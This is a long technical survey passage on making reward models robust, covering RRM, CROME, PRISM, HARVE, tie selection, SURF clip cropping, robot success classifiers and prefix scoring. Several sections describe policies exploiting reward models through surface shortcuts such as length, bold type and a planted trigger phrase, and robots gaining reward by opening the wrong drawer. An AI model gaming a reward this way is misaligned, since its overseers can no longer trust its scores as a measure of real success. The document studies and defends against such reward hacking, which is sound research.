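### RRM: answers to other questions

RRM, short for robust reward model, makes new pairs by placing answers under prompts they weren't written for. One example asks what RAM stands for in computing. The preferred answer is "Random Access Memory" in bold, and the rejected one is "Royal Air Maroc" in plain type. Similar questions about CPU and GPU also have bold preferred answers, so a classifier could learn to reward bold type. RRM combines the answers and labels each pair by three rules:

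- If both answers belong to the prompt, the original label stays.
- If only one answer belongs to the prompt, that answer wins.
- If neither belongs to the prompt, the pair is a tie.

The second rule assumes that even a rejected answer to a question is better than an answer to a different question. For the RAM question, "Royal Air Maroc" therefore ranks above "Central Processing Unit" in bold.

Liu and colleagues gave each prompt its own two answers and four borrowed from two other prompts chosen at random. These six answers make 15 pairs. One is the original pair, eight compare one of the prompt's own answers with a borrowed one, and six compare two borrowed answers and count as ties. Most of the 14 new pairs are too easy to teach much, so the researchers took a random half of them and kept those where an ordinary reward model's predicted probability differed from the label by at least 0.2.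 For a tie, this means the model gave one irrelevant answer at least a 70% chance of beating the other. Roughly a third of the sampled pairs passed, and the final set had 2.4 million pairs, including the originals.

With the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2-9b-it, RRM raised accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%. Most of the gain came from the Chat Hard category, where accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6%, while accuracy on Reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. RRM had a larger effect on policies, raising a DPO policy's length-adjusted win rate from 33.5% to 52.5% on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model to compare a policy's answers with those of GPT-4. The policy's average answer shrank from 2,416 to 1,723 characters.

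In another test, they planted a shortcut by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred answers in the training data. They then randomly added the phrase to some of a policy's answers and ran best-of-n sampling. The ordinary reward model selected answers with the phrase more often than RRM did.

Liu and colleagues argue that their pairs remove the causal link from surface features to the label. But a classifier could satisfy all three rules and still be biased if it added points for length only when an answer was on topic. The original pairs, where both answers are on topic, would still reinforce this bias. The ties, which target surface features most directly, also contributed little. Removing them lowered the length-adjusted win rate from 52.5% to 51.7%.

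### CROME: one real quality at a time

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, add pairs in which both answers are on topic and one is better in a known respect. Their method, CROME, works as follows:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists the qualities that matter for a given question, such as accuracy or conciseness.
2. It rewrites the preferred answer to be worse in one of these qualities, or the rejected answer to be better in one. The rewrite and its original form a pair, and the better version wins.
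3. To make a tie, CROME places two answers under an unrelated question. In one example, two versions of an answer about the themes of a seventeenth-century comedy appear under a question about computer cables.
4. A filter keeps the pairs on which an ordinary reward model is unsure or wrong.

CROME's rewrites change length and formatting only as a side effect. For example, making an answer more accurate may also make it longer. When both versions are paired with an unrelated question, neither the accuracy nor the extra length should raise the reward, so the pair is labeled a tie. Like RRM's ties, these cover only off-topic answers. Protection against rewarding surface features in on-topic answers therefore has to come from the quality pairs, such as those where a more concise version wins.

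The loss for a tie is the average of the two Bradley–Terry losses, one with each answer as the winner. It is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2 points.

The next table compares classifiers that Srivastava and colleagues trained from the same Gemma model on the UltraFeedback data set. Each classifier takes two answers at once and returns a preference between them.

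| Test | Standard | RRM | CROME |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RewardBench | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| RewardBench 2 | 58.0% | 62.0% | 63.6% |
| reWordBench (edited inputs) | 60.0% | 64.7% | 73.1% |
| RewardBench pairs whose correct answer is at least 100 tokens shorter | 63.5% | 67.7% | 83.2% |

The last row tests length bias most directly, and its result fits the suspicion that RRM leaves much of that bias in place, as do the lengths of the policies' answers. In these experiments, a DPO policy trained with RRM wrote longer answers than one trained with the standard model (3,774 against 3,572 characters), whereas RRM's developers found the opposite with their larger data mix. CROME's policy averaged 3,445 characters and had the best length-adjusted win rate, 59.9% against 56.2% for RRM.

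CROME's advantage over RRM is less even elsewhere. It beat RRM on 21 of the 23 edits in a reconstruction of reWordBench, but three jailbreak prompts account for about 60% of the net gain, and it did 31 points worse on an edit that appends code. On RewardBench 2, it trailed RRM in mathematics and in following precise instructions. For reward models that return a single number, the gain over RRM on RewardBench was 2.0 points instead of 5.3.

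Srivastava and colleagues also tried using paraphrases instead of unrelated questions as ties, and got lower accuracy on RewardBench. Paraphrases vary only the wording, while the quality rewrites can also differ in length, detail and structure.

### PRISM: a penalty for measured shortcuts

*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) starts from a list of shortcuts and changes the loss instead of the data. Its method, PRISM, uses group theory, the mathematics of symmetry. A group is a set of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of an image. PRISM treats changes in an answer's length or tone as transformations of this kind.

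A kernel is a function that measures how similar two answers are. It is invariant if applying any of the transformations to either answer leaves its value unchanged. Averaging an ordinary kernel over all transformed versions of both answers makes it invariant. That average is intractable for text, so in the theory, a random sample of transformations approximates it.

The working version is simpler. It measures each shortcut with a number, such as the count of characters, the share of distinct tokens, or GPT-4o's rating of how much an answer flatters the user. For each shortcut, the similarity of two answers is

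K = exp(−(difference between the two measurements)² / width²)

It equals 1 if the measurements match and approaches 0 as they move apart. PRISM takes a weighted average of K over all shortcuts and uses it in the loss, where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula:

loss = −log σ(score difference − λ₁ × K) + λ₂ × (sum of squared correlations between the scores and each shortcut)

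The first term requires a larger score difference when the two answers have similar shortcut values, because in such pairs the shortcuts can't explain the label. The effect is mild. Neither coefficient exceeds 0.1, and at λ₁ = 0.1, a pair with a score difference of 1 has a loss of 0.34 if the shortcut values match and 0.31 if they are far apart. The second term penalizes any correlation between scores and shortcuts within a training batch.

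This version lacks the invariance that motivated it, because lengthening an answer changes its character count and therefore K. As a result, the theorems about invariant kernels support few conclusions about the loss that Ye and colleagues used.

PRISM scored 87.8% on RewardBench, against 84.7% for a standard reward model built on the same 8-billion-parameter language model. On RM-Bench, PRISM's scores barely correlated with length, tone or sycophancy, while a standard model's correlated strongly with length. But PRISM still seems to favour elaborate answers, because it got 90.6% on RM-Bench's easy comparisons and 46.9% on the hard ones, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Skywork's 2024 reward model had nearly the same gap.

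These findings are compatible if PRISM removed the correlation across prompts but not the preference among answers to the same prompt, which is what affects best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found a similar split with a different length correction, which cut the average correlation between length and score across all answers from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four strongest reward models ended up favouring shorter ones. In three of them, this preference was stronger than the original length preference, whether that had been for longer or shorter answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a correction that raised a reward model's correlation with length from 0.37 to 0.44 on new data, RewardBench 2.

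### What each method must know beforehand

RRM needs no list of qualities or shortcuts, only the assumption that an answer to one prompt is a bad answer to another. Refusals are an exception. If a data set contains two dangerous requests, a refusal of one is usually a good response to the other, but RRM's second rule would rank it below a harmful answer written for that prompt. It is unclear whether this matters in practice. RRM raised scores on the Safety part of RewardBench in its developers' tests, but in the CROME comparison it lowered the Safety score for one type of classifier and raised it for another.

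CROME relies on a list of true qualities from a language model. Omitting a quality from this list is fairly harmless, because the original preference pairs still reward it. Listing the wrong qualities is worse, as Srivastava and colleagues found when they replaced the list with five mostly superficial qualities, including emoji, length and formatting. Accuracy on RewardBench dropped well below CROME's usual level.

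The quality of the model that writes the pairs also matters. With the smaller Gemma-3-27B in place of Gemini, accuracy fell from 87.8% to 85.2% on RewardBench and from 73.1% to 67.9% on reWordBench, though both figures still exceeded RRM's. The trained classifiers were 2 to 3 points more accurate on RewardBench than either language model used directly as a judge, so CROME does more than copy the writer's judgements. But every failed rewrite that passes the filter adds a wrong label to the training data. The filter favours pairs on which the ordinary reward model disagrees with the label, and wrong labels are likely to be concentrated among those pairs.

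Developers can reduce this risk by restricting or checking the rewrites. *DynaCF* (2026) makes altered copies using fixed rules for each domain rather than free rewriting by a language model. *RewardExplainer* (2026) first looks for a reward model's biases, then has GPT-4o add each bias to rejected answers and checks the results with a second GPT-4o call, which may miss the same errors as the first.

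PRISM needs a list of shortcuts and offers no direct protection against any that the list omits. Listing a feature that isn't a shortcut can also do harm. Ye and colleagues penalised the score's correlation with features including creativity and helpfulness, although a chatbot's reward model ought to reward helpfulness.

An incomplete list can even make matters worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained a policy with a reward model and a length penalty. The average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their pre-training levels. One likely reason is that hedges add length, so the penalty discourages them, and reward models already tend to score confident answers higher. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't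 change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have judged the penalty a success.

That experiment changed the score during policy training, not the classifier's training data, so it is indirect evidence about PRISM. The reasoning still applies because shortcuts are correlated, and removing one leaves the rest available. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods for reducing such biases and found that none had reported enough measurements on trained policies to rule out one shortcut replacing another.

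### Choosing ties

Ties also differ in how useful they are for training. If a classifier already gives both answers the same score, training on the pair changes nothing. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) therefore followed up their work on ties with *Selective Tie Learning*, which picks the ties with the largest score gaps. This requires no computation beyond scoring the answers. RRM's filter applies a rougher version of the same rule.

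One test of the method used a small language model that had to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better. Seven irrelevant details, such as the age of the building, were associated with the better hotel in training but with the worse one in the test. Training with 500 selected ties gave 92.1% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. In a second task, where safe answers contained more emoji in training but fewer in the test, selected ties gave 68.4% accuracy and random ties 59.3%.

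The hotel ties were constructed to be exact. In natural text, a large score gap between two answers labelled as tied may mean that the classifier relies on a shortcut, or that the answers weren't equally good. Picking the pairs with the largest gaps would then also pick the worst labelling errors. Moya and colleagues leave open how to construct reliable ties.

*Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the original method, acknowledges that the method is also limited by the accuracy of the judgement that two answers are equal. If the answers in each tie look equally good after careful inspection, training can reduce the weight on what looks good at a glance, but it can't correct errors that careful inspection also misses.

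### HARVE: editing the reward head

Another approach is to change a finished reward model and leave the data alone. For this purpose, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, built RewardHackBench, a benchmark of 1,203 pairs of a good and a flawed answer. The flaws follow 13 patterns, such as citing fake authorities, skipping a reasoning step or removing necessary caveats. For 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance, two lawyers wrote or revised the questions and good answers, GPT-5-mini produced the flawed versions, and three law students reviewed them. The two versions are almost the same length, so a classifier can't use length to tell them apart. The other 419 pairs come from an existing benchmark.

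Eight reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters preferred the good answer in 68 to 84% of test pairs. Some patterns were much harder, and one model chose the good answer only 21% of the time when the flawed answer left out caveats that the good answer included.

The reward head is the small layer that turns the language model's internal state into a score. The state for each answer is a long vector, and the head, itself a vector, assigns a weight to each entry and adds up the results. HARVE edits only the head:

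1. It takes the three or four patterns in the professional pairs on which the reward model does worst, and finds the training pairs where the model prefers the flawed answer.
2. For each pattern, it subtracts the good answer's vector from the flawed answer's and averages the differences. This gives a direction that goes with undeserved reward.
3. It reduces the head's weight along all of these directions:

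new head = old head − α × (the part of the old head that lies along the directions)

At α = 1, moving an answer's vector along these directions no longer affects its score. The values chosen for HARVE ranged from 1.10 to 2.50, so the edited models penalize such moves. At 2.50, the penalty is one and a half times what the move used to add. A good answer that shares these features will therefore lose points too.

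The baseline is fine-tuning on the same flawed examples, with five ordinary preference pairs mixed in for each example. The table gives averages over the eight models.

| | Patterns used for the edit | Other patterns | RM-Bench, hard comparisons |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 62.3% | 79.9% | 56.4% |
| Fine-tuned | 69.6% | 82.1% | 57.0% |
| HARVE | 86.2% | 80.9% | 61.7% |

HARVE is far better than fine-tuning on the patterns it targets but slightly worse on the others, where it lowered the accuracy of three models. The paper's text gives an average gain of 21.1 points on the targeted patterns, but its results for individual models average 24.0. One model, which gained 20.7 points, accounts for about half of the total improvement on RM-Bench. That benchmark also isn't a fully independent test, because the researchers considered it when choosing α.

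The training split used for fine-tuning has fewer than 1,000 examples, counting both the roughly 157 flawed ones and the ordinary pairs, while RRM's final set has 2.4 million. The result suggests that editing the head makes better use of a few examples than fine-tuning does, but it doesn't show that editing would beat RRM or CROME.

A further experiment tested whether HARVE's directions represent only style. The researchers estimated a general style direction by comparing long good answers with short ones. Removing only this direction lowered accuracy on the targeted patterns by 0.8 points on average. Removing only what remained of HARVE's directions without the style component raised it by 5.3 points, and removing the full directions raised it by 16.7. A list of familiar surface features would probably have missed much of what caused these models' errors.

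Liu and colleagues haven't yet used an edited model to select outputs or train a policy. HARVE can only remove directions found from known examples, so a policy could still gain reward from a pattern that none of the examples contain.

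## Cropped clips of behaviour

Besides editing whole outputs, a developer can make new training examples from parts of them, which requires a rule for labelling the parts. This problem arises in control tasks, such as simulated walking and robot manipulation, where researchers often learn a reward from comparisons of short clips of behaviour. *PAWS* (2026) and *SP3O* (2026) use short clips because long ones are slow to compare and hard to judge reliably.

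Because each comparison takes up a teacher's time, *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) gets more training data out of each one by cropping the clips, taking a contiguous stretch from anywhere in each. The method assumes that a teacher who prefers one clip to another would usually still prefer it if both were slightly shifted or shortened.

### The cropping algorithm

SURF's reward model gives a reward to every time step, and a clip's score is the sum of these rewards. For a labelled pair of 60-step clips, the algorithm works as follows:

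1. Draw one random length between 45 and 55 steps, to use for both clips.
2. Draw a random starting point for each clip separately, leaving room for a crop of that length.
3. Cut out the two crops.
4. Give them the label of the original pair, and train on them with the Bradley–Terry loss.

One labelled pair yields 1,441 different pairs of crops, but the crops overlap heavily, so they contain much less information than 1,441 new comparisons would.

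The two crops must be the same length because each score is a sum of per-step rewards. Suppose the model gives 0.5 to every step of both clips. Two 50-step crops both score 25, so each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A 55-step crop would score 27.5 and a 45-step crop 22.5, which gives the longer one a 99.3% chance. If the label favoured the shorter crop, training would change the rewards to correct an error caused only by the difference in length. With equal lengths, adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change either crop's chance of being preferred.

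### Labels from the model's own predictions

SURF also trains on pairs of clips that no teacher has compared, drawing as many as it needs from the policy's past behaviour. The current reward model predicts which of the two uncropped clips is better. If the predicted probability exceeds a threshold, SURF treats the prediction as a label (a "pseudo-label"), crops both clips and trains on them. Otherwise it discards the pair.

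loss = loss on labelled crops + λ × loss on confidently pseudo-labelled crops

Park and colleagues set λ to 1 in their main experiments and the threshold to 0.99 or 0.999, depending on the task. Two clips can meet the 0.99 threshold with only a small difference in reward per step. The threshold corresponds to a score difference of 4.6, which two 60-step clips reach if their rewards differ by an average of 0.08 per step, on a scale from −1 to 1. The threshold also can't remove the model's confident errors, and training on those errors reinforces them.

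### Results from 2022 and 2023

The researchers added both techniques to PEBBLE, then a leading method for learning from preferences. Their teacher was a script that picked whichever clip had the higher total true reward. On Window Open, a simulated robot-arm task, SURF needed 400 comparisons to match a policy trained directly on the true reward, while PEBBLE needed about 2,500.

That sixfold saving came from cropping and pseudo-labels together. The researchers also tested each technique separately on a simulated walking task with 100 comparisons. Each helped on its own, and the combination worked best. Cropping also beat two other ways of altering clips. Multiplying the measurements of the robot's state by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2 helped less, and adding Gaussian noise made the policy worse. Combining either one with cropping didn't improve results further.

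*Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports less favourable results with SURF's released code. SURF clearly beat PEBBLE on the walking task but had a lower average success rate on all three robot-arm tasks tested (51% against 74%, 47% against 58%, and 50% against 80%). Each average comes from five runs with a standard deviation of around 40 points, so these differences could be due to chance. Still, the results give little reason to expect SURF's saving on Window Open to carry over to other manipulation tasks.

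Hu and colleagues' method, QPA, makes 20 crops of 35 to 45 steps from each labelled pair of 50-step clips. It also queries the teacher only about the policy's recent behaviour, and uses no pseudo-labels. QPA had a higher average than SURF and PEBBLE on every task, but cropping was not the main reason. When they added the components one at a time, cropping helped in most but not all cases, and more crops per pair didn't reliably help.

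The scripted teacher is another limitation. On a task where a simulated cheetah has to run, the script rewards only forward speed, so it ranked a cheetah that was lying down but moving forward above one that was standing still. People would typically choose the opposite. QPA also outperformed PEBBLE on this task with 100 comparisons by real people, but that test didn't isolate the effect of cropping.

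### When a crop loses the deciding step

Suppose clip A earns rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 5 over four steps, and clip B earns 1, 1, 1 and 1. A wins by 5 to 4. Now take random two-step crops:

| Start of A's crop | A's rewards | A's total | B's total | Better crop |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Step 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 2 | B |
| Step 2 | 0, 0 | 0 | 2 | B |
| Step 3 | 0, 5 | 5 | 2 | A |

B's total is 2 wherever its crop starts. A therefore wins only one time in three, but the algorithm labels A as the winner every time, so two thirds of the new labels are wrong. Training on these wrong labels also raises the learned reward for the steps in which A achieved nothing.

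Cropping a clip can change which behaviour looks better when most of the value comes from one brief event, such as a plug clicking into its socket or a ball going into a goal, or when most of the harm comes from a single disastrous step. *STRAPPER* (Kang, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car that drives smoothly but hits a pedestrian. A person would prefer a car that drives crookedly and avoids the pedestrian, but a crop that leaves out the collision would make the smooth driver look better.

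SURF's crops are much milder than the two-step ones. They keep at least 45 of 60 steps, so they always include the middle 30. If the deciding step is equally likely to fall anywhere in the clip, a crop misses it about one time in six. But if it is the last step, about 90% of crops miss it. Missing the step matters less when the event has a lasting effect, for example when a window stays open and every later step earns a reward for it.

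Walking is close to the opposite case, since the true reward is given at every step for an upright body and forward speed. This may be why cropping worked so well there. Crops that varied by 20 steps in either direction still helped, though slightly less than those that varied by 10. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) also reports that the length of the labelled clips made little difference, which the researchers did not expect. It suggests that locomotion is so repetitive that a short stretch contains most of the relevant information.

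Kang and colleagues found a similar split between tasks when they trained reward models to give consistent predictions for slightly altered clips. This helped on two locomotion tasks but did poorly on two robot-arm tasks, where a tiny difference in position can decide whether the arm succeeds. They altered the clips by multiplying the state measurements by a factor between 0.995 and 1.005, so the result is only indirect evidence about cropping. Their own method uses SURF's crops and adds a loss term that pushes the model towards confident predictions. This term helped on the robot-arm tasks but hurt on the locomotion tasks.

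*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) still labels short clips according to the policy that produced them. One policy moves the larger of two cubes, which counts as better, and the other moves the smaller one. The training pairs are clips of 4 or 64 steps. The label on a four-step clip could be misleading if the clip came from before the arm had approached either cube.

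Other recent methods avoid the assumption. *SP3O* cuts behaviour into non-overlapping clips and obtains a separate preference for each pair. *PAWS* learns from fixed-length clips and then also updates the policy on whole clips, so it relies less on the model's estimates for individual steps.

### Shortened videos as partial failures

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) uses the opposite labelling rule. Its reward models take a video of a robot and an instruction, and return a progress score from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). Most of the available videos show successes, so the researchers cut successful videos short and label the clips as partial progress. They also pair successful videos with instructions that the robot did not fulfil. A vision-language model checks the resulting labels.

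The two rules are compatible because they apply to different kinds of label. SURF shortens both clips and keeps the label for which one is better. RoboReward's score measures how much of the task is complete at the end of the video, and cutting off the end of a successful video usually removes the moment when the task is completed.

Lee and colleagues tested the training data on a model with 4 billion parameters. The table shows the model's average error in points on the five-point scale.

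| Training data | All test videos | Ordinary policy runs only |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without shortened videos or changed instructions | 1.450 | 0.797 |

The shortened videos reduce error by about a fifth overall but barely change it on ordinary runs, where the failures occurred naturally. The full test set also includes artificial failures made by the same procedure as the training data, although people checked their labels. Much of the gain may therefore come from recognising this kind of artificial failure.

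The larger model, with 8 billion parameters, was useful for training real robots. Reinforcement learning with its scores as rewards raised the success rate from 5% to 50% on moving a toy monkey and from 10% to 80% on opening a drawer. With rewards from a person instead, the rates rose to 75% and 90%. Each figure comes from 20 trials.

### Success classifiers for camera images

Many robot systems use a simpler reward classifier, which takes the current camera images and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a person controls the robot for about five minutes to collect roughly 200 positive and 1,000 negative examples. The classifier trained on them is usually more than 95% accurate. Robots trained with its rewards, human demonstrations and human corrections learned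 tasks such as inserting memory cards, and succeeded almost every time. *HACTS* (2025) uses the same method, with similar numbers of examples, to teach a robot to close a bin.

An accuracy of 95% gives limited reassurance. With five negatives for every positive, a classifier that always answered "failure" would be right 83% of the time. In HACTS, the classifier also runs at every time step, so the risk of a false reward grows over an attempt, much as false alarms accumulate in erase-and-check. A policy can also learn to return to a position that the classifier wrongly accepts.

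Overall accuracy can also hide an imbalance between the two kinds of error. *GroundedDream* (2026) uses a classifier to reward attempts that a learned world model generates. The classifier judged 468 of 500 test videos correctly. It missed only 8 of the 276 successes, so the other 24 errors were failures that it accepted, about 11% of the 224 failures.

Randomly changing the images is one way to make such a classifier less brittle. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, used mixup, which blends two images and their labels in the same proportion. A blend of 70% success and 30% failure gets a label of 0.7. Unlike most augmentations, which train a classifier to ignore a change, mixup trains it to respond gradually. The aim is a reward that rises smoothly as the robot approaches its goal.

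The 2024 system also crops its images, but only to focus on a chosen area, which is preprocessing rather than augmentation. Random image crops would carry the same risk as crops in time, because removing the socket from a picture of a plug might leave the success label unjustified.

### Feeding false positives back as negatives

A policy exploits a success classifier by reaching states unlike any in the classifier's training data, some of which the classifier wrongly accepts. Singh and colleagues used two defences. In the first, a person regularly labels the image that the classifier rates most likely to show success among those collected since the last check, and the labelled image is added to the training data. The person therefore checks the most likely false positives. The second defence, VICE, treats every state that the policy visits as a negative example and keeps the original pictures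 of success as positives. Real successes can then appear among both the positives and the negatives, so the combined method adds the successes that the person confirms to the positives.

They tested these defences on a real robot that had to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box and put a book on a shelf. Training for each policy started with 80 pictures of the completed task, and the methods with human checks used 25 to 75 labels per task.

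| Defence | Mug | Cloth | Book |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Human checks | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| VICE | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These rates come from ten trials per task, but the difference between using neither defence and using both is too large to be due to chance.

Later systems often collect difficult negatives in advance. The 2024 system's developers gather extra examples if the classifier makes false positives or false negatives. *PAKT* (2026) uses about 1,500 positives and 3,000 negatives per task. The negatives deliberately include near-successes, such as a memory card that is only partly inserted or touches the wrong slot. The classifier then stays fixed during reinforcement learning, so it can't learn from new false positives that the policy finds.

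Such false positives can be hard to notice because the policy may improve at the same time. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a reward model called Robometer to train a simulated robot to open the middle of several drawers. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts in which the robot failed and opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9. When the robot was trained on the simulator's true signal instead, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6. RoboReward's 8-billion-parameter model caused the same problem.

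The formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty explains how wrong-drawer failures can become more common even when Robometer scores them below successes. Before training, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts. Most failures achieved little and scored low, so opening any drawer was an improvement. If every attempt scored its group's average, the optimal policy at β = 0.5 would raise successes from 17% to 30% of attempts and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%.

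An ordinary accuracy test misses the problem for the same reason. Robometer ranked a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but above a random wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time. *CriticHack* therefore proposes a check before training. A developer runs the initial policy, labels its attempts, and compares the average score of wrong-object failures with the average score of the attempts those failures could replace. The check correctly predicted whether such failures would increase in all nine of the paper's studies, although two of the predictions came after training.

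Their repair returns every object that the instruction doesn't mention to its original position in the simulator, then renders the images again and scores them. The policy then earns no reward for the movement of a wrong drawer. Success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. The advantage held on a real robot, where wrong-drawer failures occurred in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% after training with the original scores. The repair requires a simulator during training. For the reward models themselves, the researchers recommend adding negative examples in which the robot performs the right action on the wrong object.

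## Scoring unfinished answers

A prefix is the part of an answer that a policy has generated so far. It always starts at the beginning of the answer, whereas a crop of a behaviour clip can start anywhere. Best-of-n sampling scores only complete answers, but other methods query the reward model during generation and so need scores for prefixes.

### Methods that use the score early

Reward-guided decoding steers a policy without changing its weights. Like REFORM, it has the reward model score the text with each likely next token added, but the aim is a good answer rather than a misjudged one. It picks or samples a token according to

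log(probability of the token) + w × (score of the answer so far, including the token)

With a weight w of 1, a token that is four times less likely than another draws level if it scores 1.39 points higher.

*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) takes larger steps, sampling several versions of the next 32 tokens, keeping the one with the highest score and continuing from there. Unlike best-of-n, this method can discard a bad opening before generating the rest of the answer. But each choice is final, so if the reward model scores the first block wrongly, every later block continues from the wrong opening.

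Reinforcement learning can also use prefix scores. PPO, a common algorithm, trains a value model to predict the final reward from the answer so far, and uses the predictions to estimate which tokens raised the expected reward.

Bad prefix scores can lower a model's accuracy. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Outcomes to Processes*, had a language model with 1 billion parameters solve GSM8K problems. It got 54.0% right without guidance and 45.5% when an ordinary reward model guided it token by token. A 3-billion-parameter model fell from 61.5% to 55.0%. Best-of-16 sampling, which scores only finished answers, raised the two models to 63.5% and 70.5%. However, all the accuracies are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests a small test of 200 problems and a standard error of about 3.5 points. Best-of-8 sampling gave the smaller model only 50.5%, which is below its unguided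 score.

### What training on full answers leaves open

*A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss on full answers may give prefixes arbitrary scores. In the proof, an answer's score is the sum of contributions from its tokens, and a prefix's score is the sum over only the tokens it contains. Training constrains only the totals for full answers. A ten-token answer has ten unknown contributions but only one total, so infinitely many sets of contributions fit.

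Suppose answer A beat answer B in the training data, and three reward models all give A 1.5 and B 0.5:

| Reward model | First half of A | First half of B | Full A | Full B | Training loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 3 | −4 | 6 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.31 |

The models have the same loss but affect a search differently. Model 2 steers it towards A and model 3 towards B. If model 1 gives every prefix a score of zero, the scores cancel and the policy has no guidance until the last token.

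The theorem lets each prefix's score take any value, but a real network uses the same weights for prefixes and full answers, so some of what it learns about full answers should carry over. The evidence on how much carries over is mixed. Rashid and colleagues asked two people which of two partial summaries looked more promising, using only about ten pairs at each length. An ordinary reward model agreed with them 50%, 43% and 50% of the time on summaries cut off at a quarter, half and three quarters of their length, and 80% of the time on full summaries. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) reports a larger test, in which seven ordinary reward models picked the better answer 84–94% of the time from full answers and 48–60% of the time from first halves.

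Quamar and colleagues report much better results on 50 prompts. The correlation between partial and final scores was 0.51 after the first of four blocks and 0.97 after the third. Kendall's τ, which compares rankings, rose from 0.42 to 0.84, so the partial and final scores ranked about 71% of pairs in the same order after one block and 92% after three.

Part of the disagreement may come from how each test obtains the score. Nikulkov takes the model's output at a token in the middle of the answer, where training never used it. Quamar and colleagues give the reward model the cut text as if it were a complete answer. They also compare partial scores with the same model's final scores rather than with human preferences, so both sets of scores share the model's errors. If they pooled answers to different prompts, some of the correlation would come from the prompts, since a prompt can raise or lower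 both the partial and final scores.

### Training on prefixes

The remedy that Rashid and colleagues propose is to cut both answers in a preference pair to the same length and keep the label:

prefix loss = −log σ(score of the winner's prefix − score of the loser's prefix)

They apply this loss at many lengths. They acknowledge that the label may not describe the prefixes themselves, since people compared only the full answers. But they prove that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, the loss leads to

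σ(score of prefix 1 − score of prefix 2) = chance that an answer starting with prefix 1 beats one starting with prefix 2

If answers with one opening beat answers with another 70% of the time, the first opening should score 0.85 higher. Individual labels may be wrong for the openings, but their average measures how well answers with those openings tend to turn out.

The proof also assumes that a single score for each opening can account for all the win rates between them. This requires the score differences to add up. If opening 1 should score 0.85 above opening 2, and opening 2 should score 0.85 above opening 3, then opening 1 has to score 1.70 above opening 3. Real win rates may not follow this pattern, and when they don't, no reward model can match all of them, however flexible it is.

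When summarising Reddit posts, guidance from an ordinary reward model produced summaries with an average reward of 1.57, as scored by a separate reward model. Prefix training raised this to 2.06 when tokens were still chosen greedily, and to 2.36 with sampling. Best-of-10 reached 2.20, and a policy trained with PPO reached 2.41. The prefix-trained model had also received an extra round of training, which may account for some of its advantage. On dialogues, its improvement over the ordinary reward model wasn't statistically significant.

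### Three rules and one example

Keeping the label is one of at least three possible rules for prefixes:

- Inherited label: if one answer beat another, its prefix beats the other's prefix.
- Score consistency: if one answer scores at least as high as another, each of its prefixes scores at least as high as the other's prefix of the same length.
- Expected final score: a prefix scores the average of what its possible continuations would score.

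Consider a question about the price of a $40 coat after a 25% discount. Answer A begins "25% of $40 is $10" but concludes that the coat costs $20. Answer B begins with a correct but unhelpful conversion of the price to cents and eventually reaches $30. B is the better answer even though A has the better opening. Suppose a policy would finish correctly 90% of the time from A's opening and 70% from B's, and that a correct answer scores 1 and an incorrect one 0.

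| Rule | Scores for the two openings |
|---|---|
| Inherited label, this pair alone | B's opening higher |
| Inherited label, many such pairs | A's opening higher by 0.41 |
| Score consistency | Equal |
| Expected final score | 0.9 for A's opening, 0.7 for B's |

If ties between equally good answers are labelled at random, answers with A's opening win 60% of the time. The other 40% of the inherited labels favour B's opening, including the label in this example. With enough data, these errors only add noise. But a long prefix rarely appears twice in a data set, so the reward model has to average over similar prefixes instead.

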